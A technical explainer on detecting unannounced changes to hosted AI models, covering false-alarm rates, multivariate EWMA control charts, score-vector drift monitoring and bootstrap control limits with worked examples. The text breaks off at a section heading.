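# Calibrating false alarms when monitoring a deployed AI model for silent change: multivariate EWMA charts with bootstrap limits

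## What is a silent model update, and what counts as a false alarm?

A silent model update is a change that a provider makes, without announcing it, to a hosted AI model, its settings or the software that serves it. Most developers who build on large language models don't have a copy of the model. They send a prompt and a model name to the provider's application programming interface (API), which returns text. The provider can change what runs under that name at any time. An application may then start to fail even though its code hasn't changed, and the results of a safety test from a few months earlier may apply to a model that is no longer available.

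People who depend on such a model can monitor its outputs and set an alarm for when they start to look different. But a language model often answers the same question differently even when nothing has changed, so an alarm sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes go off by chance. Whoever sets the alarm needs to know how often that will happen. Manufacturers had the same problem a century ago when checking machine-made parts, and the vocabulary still comes from the control chart, the tool they adopted.

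### What can change behind a name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by layer. At the model layer, a provider can train the weights (the numbers set by training) further, replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or quantize it (store the weights at lower numerical precision) to save money. The system layer includes everything outside the weights, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), the safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, the routing that decides where a request goes, and the amount of computation each answer may use. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and swaps of one model for another in mid-conversation.

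Under one definition, a change is silent only if it "materially affects user-facing behavior". Dropping "materially" is more practical for monitoring, because a test on outputs can detect a difference, but somebody has to judge afterwards whether it matters.

Users can see very little of this. They get the text and some technical data. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists the headers sent with each response, including a processing time, a request number and a version. The version refers to the interface, not the model, and is currently 2020-10-01 for every model. Responses also carry a model name, but the provider fills it in, and Abraham and Bucknall found no developer with a public mechanism for checking it. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of text, which are a far finer signal than the text alone. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6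 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, offers neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is).

### Documented cases

Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation and APIs of nine model developers and seven hosting companies on 29 questions. One rater assigned the scores, and a co-author audited the evidence. All nine developers expose versioned model names. Five document a name that a customer can pin to one fixed snapshot, and two list the snapshot each alias currently points to. None lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one in the safety report. Eight keep release notes, but only three or four (the paper's text and its score disagree) record changes in the behaviour of a model already on sale.

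The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often silent updates happen. It does show how much the model behind a name can change while the name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek moved the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded those releases in public notes, so they were not strictly silent, but a developer who relied on the name alone would not have known about them.

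A case involving the chatbot Grok looks more like a silent update. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument from 0 to 100. Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Grok 4 on its public web page gave scores from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Between 8 and 11 November, the same page gave scores from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0. The mean score through the API was 24.8 in both periods. The standard deviation on the web page fell from 30.6 to 2.0, so the spread of the scores changed at least as much as their level.

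Both rounds were exploratory and had fewer runs than the later ones, but a jump from near-random scores to a band five points wide is hard to attribute to a small sample. The cause is known only secondhand. On 7 November, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, reposted a message that cited internal sources about new system prompts. Anyone who monitored only the API would have missed the change.

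In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults degraded the answers API customers received from Claude, Anthropic's model family, although no one had decided to change the model. According to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's account, a routing error misdirected some requests, affecting 16% of those to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. A misconfigured set of servers corrupted some outputs, and a latent compiler bug disrupted the step that picks the next piece of text. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's dates for one of the faults, which ran from 5 August to 4 September and for most of that month affected only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Such a fault is hard for any monitor to detect because most of the outputs it collects are normal.

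Even the provider can struggle to tell a regression from normal variation, which is the central problem in monitoring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the product around the model; the API was unaffected. Anthropic had explained one change to users in the product, a lower default for how long the model reasons, but the other two were unannounced regressions. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour, and on 16 April a new line in the system prompt capped the length of answers. The prompt change had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set after the complaints. The company writes that the early reports were "challenging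 to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback".

Outside monitors have caught changes too: Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, reports several undisclosed ones.

### What providers promise about versions

The usual advice to developers worried about silent updates is to pin a version, which means requesting one dated or numbered snapshot instead of a general model name. How much this helps depends on the provider.

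Anthropic makes the firmest commitment. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and to release any new version under a new ID. Since the 4.6 generation, this also covers names without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. Older short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, are aliases for the most recent dated snapshot, so the model behind them can change. The commitment explicitly excludes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which may change under a fixed ID. Anthropic names an infrastructure update as "the most likely cause" if a stable model starts to behave differently.

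OpenAI recommends pinning model versions and running your own evaluations as the best way to get consistent behaviour. On the same page, it warns that behaviour differs between snapshots but does not promise that a snapshot never changes. For example, OpenAI's changelog shows that on 25 September 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release, and kept both names. It announced the fix and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The name chat-latest, by contrast, is meant to point to different models over time, and OpenAI re-pointed it in June, August and October.

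Google says its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Google's cloud platform also has an alias that automatically points to the newest stable model.

So pinning protects against most changes to the model, if the provider keeps its promise not to alter a pinned version, but much less against changes to the system around the model. Because outsiders can't check whether the provider keeps that promise, monitoring the outputs is still worthwhile for a customer who has pinned everything.

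### Three ways to measure false alarms

Suppose a developer collects a model's outputs for two weeks, during which she assumes the model is unchanged. These outputs are the reference sample, and the later outputs she checks for change are the monitored stream. The stream is in control as long as it follows the same probability distribution as the reference sample. At each check, she summarizes the recent outputs in a single number that tends to grow as they depart from the reference sample. If this number exceeds a threshold called the control limit, the chart raises an alarm. A false alarm is one raised while the stream is still in control.

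"The false-alarm rate" can mean several things. The pointwise false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that an in-control chart is above its limit at a given time. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations until the first alarm, which is a false alarm if the stream is in control. A developer with a budget or a contract may care more about the probability of at least one false alarm within a stated period, such as a year.

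If the checks are independent and there is one per observation, α determines the other two. The chance that the first false alarm comes at check *k* is (1 − α)^(*k* − 1) × α, because the chart must raise no alarm at the first *k* − 1 checks and then raise one at check *k*. The mean of this distribution is 1/α. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − α)^*n*.

With α = 0.001, the mean wait for a false alarm is 1,000 checks, but the first one usually comes sooner. The chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 checks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and half of all such charts will have given one by check 693. The mean is higher because a minority of very long waits pulls it up. For a developer who checks once an hour, the figures are as follows.

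| α | Mean wait for a false alarm | Chance of one within 1,000 checks | Chance of one within a year (8,760 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 checks (4 days) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 checks (6 weeks) | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 checks (14 months) | 9.5% | 58% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 checks (11 years) | 1.0% | 8.4% |

A low false alarm rate per check can therefore still produce frequent false alarms. An auditor who checks fifty models every hour at α = 0.001 should expect more than one a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly checks on one model down to 5%, the developer needs an α of about 0.000006, at which the average wait for a false alarm is more than 19 years.

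The share of alarms that turn out to be false also depends on how often the model really changes, so it differs from all of these numbers. At α = 0.001, a chart that checks hourly and restarts after every alarm will produce almost nine false alarms a year. If the provider makes two real changes in that year and the chart catches both, about four alarms in five are still false.

Converting between the three measures also assumes that successive chart values are independent, which they are not when the chart averages over recent outputs. Two successive averages share most of their data, so when one exceeds the limit, the next is likely to exceed it too. False alarms therefore cluster, and the mean wait for the first one is no longer 1/α. A designer who reports only α has not specified how long a user can expect to go without a false alarm.

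### Alarms that are right but unwanted

Under all of these definitions, an alarm is false if it goes off when the distribution of outputs has not changed. Users tend to use the term more loosely, to mean that the alarm wasted their time.

Suppose a provider moves a model to different hardware and the outputs shift slightly, with no effect on anyone's application. An alarm would be correct because the distribution has changed, and with enough data a sensitive test will detect even a tiny shift. Numerical noise in the servers can produce some variation of this kind with no update at all. An alarm triggered by the image fix to GPT-6 Sol and Luna would also have been correct for anyone monitoring image tasks, even though the change was an improvement that OpenAI had already announced.

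The reference sample can also cause problems if it contains faulty outputs. A developer who collected one from Sonnet 4 in late August 2025 would have included some outputs from the faulty servers and treated them as normal. When Anthropic repaired the fault in September, the stream would have departed from the reference. An alarm then would have correctly detected a change, but the change was an improvement. "In control" means only that the stream is like the reference sample, not that the model is working well.

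Opinions differ on what providers owe users when a model changes. Chauvin accepts small changes but thinks providers should disclose all of them so that customers can check their own uses. On that view, an alarm set off by a harmless server change is not false. Abraham and Bucknall would base the response on the size and kind of change. If drift on a large set of prompts passed a calibrated threshold, the provider would have to update its documentation. A shift in capabilities, or in refusals on a fixed safety test, would require a full re-evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall mean their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

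A customer can make a similar split privately by treating the alarm as a reason to rerun the tests that matter to the application, then using the results to decide whether anything needs fixing. Alternatively, the customer can make the chart less sensitive, for instance by collecting the reference sample over a longer period so that it includes ordinary variation between servers. This reduces false alarms but also makes it harder to detect a real change no bigger than that variation.

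## How does a multivariate EWMA chart detect a change?

A language model's outputs vary a lot, so a chart that plots them one at a time will usually miss a small change. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots an average of the observations so far, with most of the weight on recent ones. Random variation largely cancels out in this average, but a lasting shift remains. The multivariate version, or MEWMA, does this for several measurements at once. *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Lowry, Woodall and colleagues, 1992) introduced it for industrial quality control.

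### From outputs to one plotted number

The developer first turns each output into a short list of numbers, its features. For a chatbot these might be the length of an answer and the number of sentences in it. Let *x*_i be the features of output *i*, after she has subtracted their in-control means. The average starts at *z*_0 = 0, and each new output updates it:

*z*_i = λ*x*_i + (1 − λ)*z*_(i−1)

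The smoothing parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest observation. With λ = 0.1, the newest observation has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. With λ = 1, the chart uses only the newest observation and becomes the T² chart, which Harold Hotelling published in 1947.

To judge whether *z*_i is unusually far from zero, the developer needs to know how much it varies when nothing has changed. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, which holds the variance of each one and the covariance of each pair. If the outputs are independent, the variances of the weighted terms add up to λ²[1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + …]Σ, with *i* terms in the bracket. This is a geometric series, and its sum is

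Cov(*z*_i) = λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2*i*)] × Σ

The factor in square brackets starts small and approaches 1. In the long run, the average has 1/19 of the variance of a single output at λ = 0.1, and 1/199 at λ = 0.01. After ten outputs at λ = 0.01, the variance is only 18% of its long-run value, so a chart that used the long-run covariance from the first day would be too insensitive at first. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006) point out in their review *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* that the exact formula gives a faster response to early changes.

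The plotted number is the squared distance of the average from zero, scaled by this covariance:

T²_i = *z*_iᵀ Cov(*z*_i)⁻¹ *z*_i

With one feature, T² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the average and its in-control mean. With several features, the inverse covariance matrix also adjusts for the correlations between them. The chart raises an alarm when T² exceeds the control limit. It has no lower limit, because a small T² means the average is close to its in-control mean.

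### Why not a separate chart for each feature?

Separate charts for each feature are easier to read, but their false alarms add up. A conventional chart with limits at three standard deviations has a pointwise false-alarm rate of 0.0027, or one false alarm in 370 observations on average. Ten such charts on independent features would together give one about every 37 observations. The developer could widen all the limits to compensate, but it is hard to work out how much to widen them if the features are correlated.

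Correlation also causes separate charts to miss changes. Suppose answer length and number of sentences have a correlation of 0.9. One day the average length is 1.5 standard deviations above normal and the average number of sentences is 1.5 below. Neither figure is unusual on its own, but long answers with few sentences are very unusual for this model, and T² is 45. If both figures had been 1.5 standard deviations above normal, T² would have been only 2.4.

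This happens with real data too. The textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* has an example with 20 groups of four measurements on two strongly correlated properties. The T² chart flags two of the groups, while separate charts for the two properties flag none.

The drawback is that a T² alarm doesn't identify the feature that changed. The developer has to look at the individual averages afterwards.

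### A worked example

If two uncorrelated features have a known mean and covariance and the average is normally distributed, then T² has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a mean of 2, while the stream is in control. T² exceeds a value *c* with probability e^(−*c*/2). Setting this probability to α = 0.001 gives a control limit of −2 ln 0.001, or 13.8.

A limit of 13.8 sets the pointwise false-alarm rate. At this limit, the in-control average run length is more than 1,000 observations because the false alarms cluster. Lowry's original design instead used simulation to find the limit that gave a chosen average run length.

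Suppose a silent update causes a lasting shift of half a standard deviation in one feature. The average eventually shifts by the same amount, which adds 0.5² divided by λ/(2 − λ) to the expected T². The table gives this increase for three values of λ, along with the probability that T² is above 13.8 at any one time after the average has settled. The last column is for a shift of four standard deviations that happens after the chart has been running for a long time.

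| λ | Added to expected T² by a shift of 0.5 | Chance of being above the limit after that shift | Observations until a shift of 4 lifts expected T² above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no memory) | 0.25 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.75 | 9% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 49.75 | over 99.9% | 7 |

A chart without memory is hardly more likely to raise an alarm after the small shift than before it. With λ = 0.01 the change is unmistakable, but only after the average has had time to move. The average reflects half of the shift after 7 observations at λ = 0.1 and after 69 at λ = 0.01. The expected T² of the slower chart passes the limit of 13.8 after 67 observations. At λ = 0.1 the expected T² levels off at 6.75, but random variation will eventually push the observed T² over the limit, possibly before the slower chart crosses it. The advantage of a long memory is clearer for smaller shifts. A shift of a fifth of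 a standard deviation adds 0.76 to the expected T² at λ = 0.1 and 7.96 at λ = 0.01.

A shorter memory, meaning a larger λ, suits temporary faults better. If a fault lasts only 20 observations, an average with λ = 0.01 moves 18% of the way to the faulty level before the outputs return to normal, while an average with λ = 0.1 moves 88% of the way.

A long memory also makes the chart slow to react when the average happens to be on the opposite side of zero from the shift, a problem called inertia. At λ = 0.01, an average that starts two of its own standard deviations on the opposite side needs about 25 observations to return to zero after a shift of half a standard deviation. Lowry and colleagues studied the worst cases and advise always running a memoryless Hotelling chart alongside the MEWMA, so that a large change triggers an alarm at once. The second chart adds its own false alarms, so the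 developer has to set both limits a little higher.

The numbers in the table also apply to shifts in both features. For normal data, the average run length depends on a shift δ only through δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, its squared size after scaling by the covariance Σ. A shift in both features is therefore as easy to detect as a shift in one with the same value of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

In practice the developer has to estimate the mean and covariance from the reference sample and raise the limit to allow for errors in those estimates. For a memoryless chart on two normally distributed features, a standard formula in Bersimis and colleagues gives a limit of 15.1 with 100 reference observations and 13.9 with 1,000. The formula doesn't apply to a chart with a long memory, where the same error in the mean matters much more because the average varies so little.

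### Watching a fitted model

A MEWMA chart detects changes in the mean of whatever features the developer has chosen. An update can change how outputs depend on inputs without changing those means, for example by making answers longer for some prompts and shorter for others. To detect this kind of change with the chart, Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022) fit a model that predicts an output *y* from an input *x*, then monitor how well its parameters still fit new data (*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*). For a deployed AI model, the fitted model would be a small predictor that the developer builds herself and whose parameters she knows, not the provider's language model.

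For each observation they compute the score vector, the gradient of the fitted model's log-likelihood with respect to its parameters θ:

*s*(θ; *x*, *y*) = ∇_θ log P(*y* | *x*; θ)

Each entry is the rate at which the observation's log-likelihood would rise if one parameter increased, so a positive entry means that a slightly higher value of that parameter fits the observation better. At the true parameters, the positive and negative entries average to zero. The gradient of log P is ∇P/P, so its mean is the integral of (∇P/P) × P over all possible outputs, which equals the gradient of the integral of P. That gradient is zero because P always integrates to 1.

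If the relation between input and output changes, the old parameters are no longer the true ones and the mean score moves away from zero. In a linear regression with normal errors of variance σ², for instance, the score is the prediction error times the input, divided by σ². If the true coefficients change by Δθ, the mean score becomes E[*xx*ᵀ]Δθ/σ². A MEWMA chart detects changes in a mean, so it can detect a change in the relation by monitoring the scores.

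The chart can detect a change even when the predictor makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60% of borderline medical requests and 80% of borderline legal ones, and a developer sends equal numbers of each. Her predictor's best guess is always "refuse", which is wrong 30% of the time. After a silent update, the chatbot refuses 45% of the medical requests and 95% of the legal ones. The predictor is now wrong for 55% of the medical requests and 5% of the legal ones, which is still 30% overall. The overall refusal rate also stays at 70%.

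The mean scores do change. If the predictor is a logistic regression with one parameter for each kind of request, the score for the medical parameter is *y* − 0.6 on a medical request (where *y* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise) and zero on a legal one. Its mean falls from 0 to −0.075, and the mean for the legal parameter rises from 0 to 0.075. A refitted regression would predict "comply" for medical requests and be wrong only 25% of the time.

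The scores have a mean of exactly zero only if the predictor has the right form, although maximum-likelihood fitting always makes them average zero over the data used for the fit. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a broad class of models, a small change in the parameters must shift the mean score. They expect large changes to shift it too but know of no general proof. The method also needs a likelihood that is differentiable in the parameters, which rules out decision trees in their usual form.

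The chart can also miss a change in spread. A regression fitted by squared error models only the average output, so if the outputs become more or less variable around the same average, the mean score stays at zero. Such a chart would have missed part of the change in Grok's credibility scores, whose spread collapsed when their mean jumped. A developer could include the squared deviation from the usual score as a feature to catch a change in spread alone. T² can also rise when only the mix of inputs changes, because the scores then vary more, though their mean stays at zero.

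### Charts of the error rate

The older approach monitors how often the predictor is wrong. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, record a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, then take an EWMA of the results. The chart raises an alarm when this average exceeds the long-run error rate by *L* standard deviations of the average. They recommend λ = 0.2. The method works with any classifier because it uses only whether each prediction was right.

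They use simulation to find the *L* that gives a target average run length, then summarize the results in formulas that depend on the error rate. The printed formulas need checking before use. At an error rate of 10%, the formula for an average run length of 1,000 gives a limit of 1.9 standard deviations, while the one for 400 gives 3.4. These can't both be right, because a longer average run length means rarer false alarms, which require a higher limit.

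Ross and colleagues knew that a relation can change without affecting the error rate. They set such cases aside as "very rare" and unimportant, because the classifier performs as well as before. Zhang and colleagues reply that refitting the classifier could make it perform better. The two groups disagree about what the alarm is for. Someone who wants to know when a classifier has got worse can reasonably watch its errors, but someone looking for silent updates uses the classifier only to detect changes in the provider's model, and watching errors would miss changes that leave the error rate the same.

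Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of chart on 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company. They trained models on data from 2003 to 2005 to predict default, set the limits using 2006 data, and monitored data from January 2007 to August 2008, with λ = 0.001 for both charts. The score chart was consistently above its limit from about March 2007, and the error-rate chart from about January 2008. The results were almost the same for a logistic regression and a small neural network.

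Ten months is a large difference, but this is one historical episode, and nobody knows exactly when the relation began to change. The change may have begun before monitoring started. A separate chart for the model's intercept, adjusted for correlations with the other parameters, was above its centre line from about June 2006, in the middle of the period whose data were used to set the limits. The score chart also does better in the paper's simulations, where the time of the change is known.

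### Setting the limit from held-out data

Score vectors are rarely normal, so the limit of 13.8 doesn't apply to them. Zhang and colleagues also scale T² by the covariance of single scores instead of the covariance of their average, which makes the plotted values much smaller. At λ = 0.01, the equivalent of 13.8 would be about 0.07. They therefore take the limit from data. They split the reference sample in two, fit the model to the first part, and run the chart over the second. The limit is the 1 − α sample quantile of the resulting T² values, so for α = 0.001, one in a thousand of those values exceeds it.

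This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs many observations because only the most extreme ones determine the limit. If the second part has 1,000 observations and α is 0.001, the limit depends on the one or two largest values. Even if all 1,000 were independent, a limit set at the largest would have a true false-alarm rate above 0.002 about one time in seven. The relative error in the rate is about 1/√(*m*α), where *m* is the size of the second part. For α = 0.001, that is roughly a third with 10,000 observations and a tenth with 100,000.

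T² values on a chart with a long memory are strongly correlated. At λ = 0.01 and with normal data, two values 34 observations apart have a correlation of about one half. A run of 1,000 values gives about as much information about the average T² as ten independent values. Many runs of this length include no very extreme stretch, so their largest value is too low to use as a limit.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the centre of the chart from the second part of the data, which sets the limit, and this causes a further problem. The average stays closer to the centre on the data used to calculate it than it will on new data. With 1,000 observations and λ = 0.01, the variance around the centre is about 50% higher for new data than for the data that set the limit. For two normal features, this alone raises the false-alarm rate from 0.001 to about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem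 with the covariance by estimating it from the first part. They don't do the same for the centre because, if the relation had already drifted between the two parts, a centre from the first would make the limit too high. The error is small in the credit example, where the second part contains tens of thousands of customers.

Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, measured the split-sample limit's false-alarm rate in smaller samples. They simulated a linear regression with 2,000 reference observations, used half of them to set the limit, and chose λ = 0.01 and α = 0.001. Over 50 repetitions, the actual false-alarm rate rose above 0.06, more than sixty times the intended rate. In a simulation of two masses joined by springs, with 3,000 reference observations and little noise, it was nearly a hundred times too high. Apley and his colleagues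 had designed the earlier split-sample method for much larger samples or larger values of α. At α = 0.01, its limit was much more accurate.

For α = 0.001, Wu and Apley recommend at least 10,000 observations in the second part alone. A developer who collects one output an hour would need almost fourteen months, and the provider would have to leave the model unchanged the whole time. Wu and Apley's nested bootstrap avoids the split by resampling the predictor's training data.

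## How is the bootstrap limit computed, and what does the .632 correction do?

A control limit has to account for two sources of random variation. Future outputs will vary, and the predictor is slightly off because the developer fitted it to one reference sample, when another sample would have given different parameters. If she could collect a thousand reference samples from the unchanged model, she could fit a predictor to each, run a chart over fresh outputs each time, and set the limit from the results. She has only one sample, so she can use the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron published in 1979, to imitate the others by drawing *n* observations at random, with replacement, from the *n* she has. Some observations then appear more than once and others not at all.

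In a bootstrap sample of *n* draws with replacement from *n* observations, the probability that a given observation is never drawn is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is close to e⁻¹, or 0.368, unless *n* is very small. Each bootstrap sample therefore leaves out about 36.8% of the data, called the out-of-bag observations. These can stand in for future data because they weren't used to fit the predictor.

### Two nested loops

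Wu and Apley keep the chart of Zhang and colleagues and change only how they compute the limit. Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Fit the predictor to the whole reference sample, with cross-validation to choose its tuning settings. Compute the score vectors, their mean and their covariance matrix. The live chart will use these.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and refit the predictor to it with the same tuning settings.
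3. Compute scores under the refitted predictor. Those of the bootstrap sample give the mean and covariance matrix for the simulated charts. Those of the out-of-bag observations form a pool.
4. Draw scores from the pool, with replacement, to make a simulated stream. Compute its moving average from a start at zero, divide each value by √*k* (a correction derived below), and compute T².
5. Repeat step 4 many times for each refit, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for many refits. At each time *i*, set the control limit at the value that a fraction α of the simulated T² values exceed.

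In their main examples, Wu and Apley used 100 refits and 200 streams per refit, which gives 20,000 simulated values at each time. With α = 0.001, the limit is just below the 20 largest.

The outer loop, over refits, represents uncertainty in the predictor, and the inner loop represents the randomness of future outputs. If the developer skipped the outer loop and resampled the scores from her original fit, the limit would be too low. Those scores average zero by construction, so her simulated streams would all be centred on zero, but the real stream will not be. For two normally distributed scores and λ = 0.01, a target false-alarm rate of 0.001 would become an actual rate of about 0.0019 with 2,000 reference observations and 0.03 with 200.

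The pool contains only out-of-bag scores for the same reason. A predictor adapts to the data used to fit it, so it performs better on those data than it will on new data. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of 3D printing that still uses the split-sample limit, defends the split because using the same data to fit the predictor and set the limit would understate the variability and cause extra false alarms. The bootstrap keeps the two uses separate without giving up half the sample, because every observation helps to fit the final predictor and also contributes out-of-bag scores to the pool.

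The limit grows over time because T² is scaled by the covariance of single scores, while the average starts at zero and becomes more variable as observations accumulate. For two normal scores with *n* = 2,000, λ = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the correct limit is about 0.0014 at the first observation and 0.063 at the hundredth, and it settles near 0.076. Wu and Apley prove that the bootstrap limit also settles, so a developer can compute it for the first several hundred observations and then hold it constant.

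Most of the computing time goes into the refits, which can run in parallel because they don't depend on each other. For a small neural network and 50 refits, the whole calculation took 3.2 minutes on eight processor cores, or about 0.7 minutes when Wu and Apley spread the refits over ten jobs. Computing the split-sample limit took 0.5 to 0.7 minutes.

Step 2 keeps the tuning settings because, if she reran the cross-validation for every refit, the simulated predictors could differ in structure from the one on the live chart. A predictor with many parameters, or strongly correlated ones, can have a covariance matrix that is hard to invert. In that case, Wu and Apley add the same small constant to the matrix's diagonal in the live and simulated charts. For a neural network, they refit the whole network each time but chart only the scores of the last layer's parameters, as Zhang and colleagues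 recommended.

### Where the factor k comes from

The simulated averages vary more than the real ones will, and *k* measures by how much. Two abbreviations keep the formulas short. Let

*v*_i = λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2*i*)] and *r*_i = 1 − (1 − λ)^*i*

The first is the variance of the moving average after *i* observations, relative to the variance of a single score. The second is the fraction of a lasting shift that appears in the average by then.

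Consider the live chart first. Let θ⁰ be the true parameters of the predictor and **I** the covariance matrix of the scores at θ⁰, which is also the Fisher information. Random variation in the stream contributes *v*_i**I** to the covariance of the average. The fitted parameters θ̂ also miss θ⁰ by a random amount whose covariance is **I**⁻¹/*n*, a standard result for maximum-likelihood fits in large samples. An error of θ̂ − θ⁰ shifts the mean score by about −**I**(θ̂ − θ⁰), and the covariance of that shift is **I**(**I**⁻¹/*n*)**I**, or **I**/*n*. The predictor stays fixed throughout monitoring, so this error never averages out. The chart absorbs it gradually, as it would any other lasting shift. Adding the two parts gives

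Cov(live average) ≈ (*v*_i + *r*_i²/*n*) **I**

In the simulation there is a third part. Every stream from one refit comes out of the same pool, which holds only about 0.368*n* scores. By chance, the average of the pool differs from the average of the population behind it, and the covariance of that difference is **I**/(0.368*n*). All the streams from the pool inherit the difference as a lasting shift. Hence

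Cov(simulated average) ≈ (*v*_i + *r*_i²/*n* + *r*_i²/(0.368*n*)) **I** = (*v*_i + 3.72*r*_i²/*n*) **I**

The 3.72 is 1 + 1/0.368, or 1 + e. The 1 belongs to the fit and the 2.72 to the small pool. Real monitoring has nothing like the pool, because live outputs come from the model itself. Wu and Apley therefore take the ratio of the two covariances,

*k*(λ, *i*, *n*) = (*v*_i + 3.72*r*_i²/*n*) / (*v*_i + *r*_i²/*n*)

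and divide the simulated averages by its square root. The mean of the scores used to fit the predictor is zero or nearly so, which means that this divides T², and with it the limit, by *k*.

At the first observation, *k* is barely above 1. With λ = 0.01 and *n* = 2,000, it reaches 1.09 after 69 observations and 1.25 in the long run. The long-run value is *k* = (*n* + 3.72*w*)/(*n* + *w*), where *w* = (2 − λ)/λ is the number of outputs a plain average would need to be as steady as the chart's moving average. This number is 199 for λ = 0.01 and 19 for λ = 0.1. The correction therefore matters when the reference sample size *n* is not much larger than *w*.

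| Long-run *k* | *n* = 200 | *n* = 2,000 | *n* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 2.36 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

By this formula, a developer with 200 reference observations and λ = 0.01 who left out the correction would set her limit more than twice as high as it should be. With *n* = 2,000, the limit would be 25% too high, which for two normal scores would lower the false-alarm rate from the intended 0.001 to about 0.0002. The chart would also be slower to detect real changes.

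Wu and Apley describe this correction in two incompatible ways. In their abstract, they write that a standard nested bootstrap "substantially underestimates the variability of the monitoring statistic". Their theorem shows that it overestimates the variability, since *k* is always greater than 1, and they remark that without the correction the limit is "typically far too large". The algebra supports the theorem. A bootstrap with no outer loop does underestimate the variability, so they may have confused the two in the abstract. Someone writing code from the abstract could multiply by √*k* instead of dividing, which would leave the limit too high by a factor of *k*², or about 1.55 at *n* = 2,000 and λ = 0.01.

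The 20,000 simulated values also carry less information than independent values would, because all 200 streams from one refit share its fitting error and its pool average. With λ = 0.01, those shared errors account for roughly 30% of the variance of the simulated averages at *n* = 2,000 and about 80% at *n* = 200. At *n* = 200, the developer is therefore estimating a one-in-a-thousand event mostly from 100 refits, and a few unlucky ones can supply nearly all of the top 20 values. With a small reference sample, she would do better to use her computing time for more refits than for more streams per refit.

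### Efron's .632 estimator is a different correction

The name of the correction suggests a close relative of a well-known method, and the resemblance is misleading. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, wanted to know how often a classifier would be wrong on new cases. Its error rate on its own training data is too low, because the classifier has adapted to them. Its error rate on out-of-bag cases is too high, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63.2% of the distinct cases, and a classifier that learns from less data makes more mistakes. Efron took a weighted average of the optimistic figure and the pessimistic one:

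estimated error = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error

He justified the weights by distance. Training cases are at distance zero from the training data. Out-of-bag cases are farther from the bootstrap sample than a new case would be from the full sample, by a factor of about 1/0.632. Mixing the two with these weights gives about the same average distance as a new case, and so about the right error if error grows in proportion to distance.

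Efron called this motivation weak and allowed that the estimator's success might be a fluke. That success came in his five simulation experiments, which had only 14 or 20 training cases each. In the experiment with 14 cases and two predictors, the estimator's mean squared error was 0.0138, compared with 0.0206 for leave-one-out cross-validation and 0.0129 for an ideal estimator given the average optimism in advance.

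The .632 estimator underestimates the error rate when a classifier memorizes its training data. *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) gives the example of a rule that copies the label of the nearest training case, when the two labels are equally likely and the predictors carry no information about them. The true error rate is 0.5, but the training error is zero, so the .632 estimate averages 0.632 × 0.5, or 0.316. The paper's revised estimator, .632+, moves the weight on the out-of-bag error from 0.632 towards 1 as overfitting increases.

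Wu and Apley's algorithm does none of this mixing. It puts only out-of-bag scores into the simulated streams, so it has no optimism from training scores to balance. Its 0.368 is the share of the data in the pool, not a weight. The factor *k* then removes the excess variance that a small pool creates. However, Efron showed that the out-of-bag error is almost the same as the error from a cross-validation that leaves out half the sample at a time. For prediction error, then, a bootstrap refit behaves like a fit to *n*/2 observations, while the formula for *k* treats it as a fit to *n*.

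### Do out-of-bag observations behave like new data?

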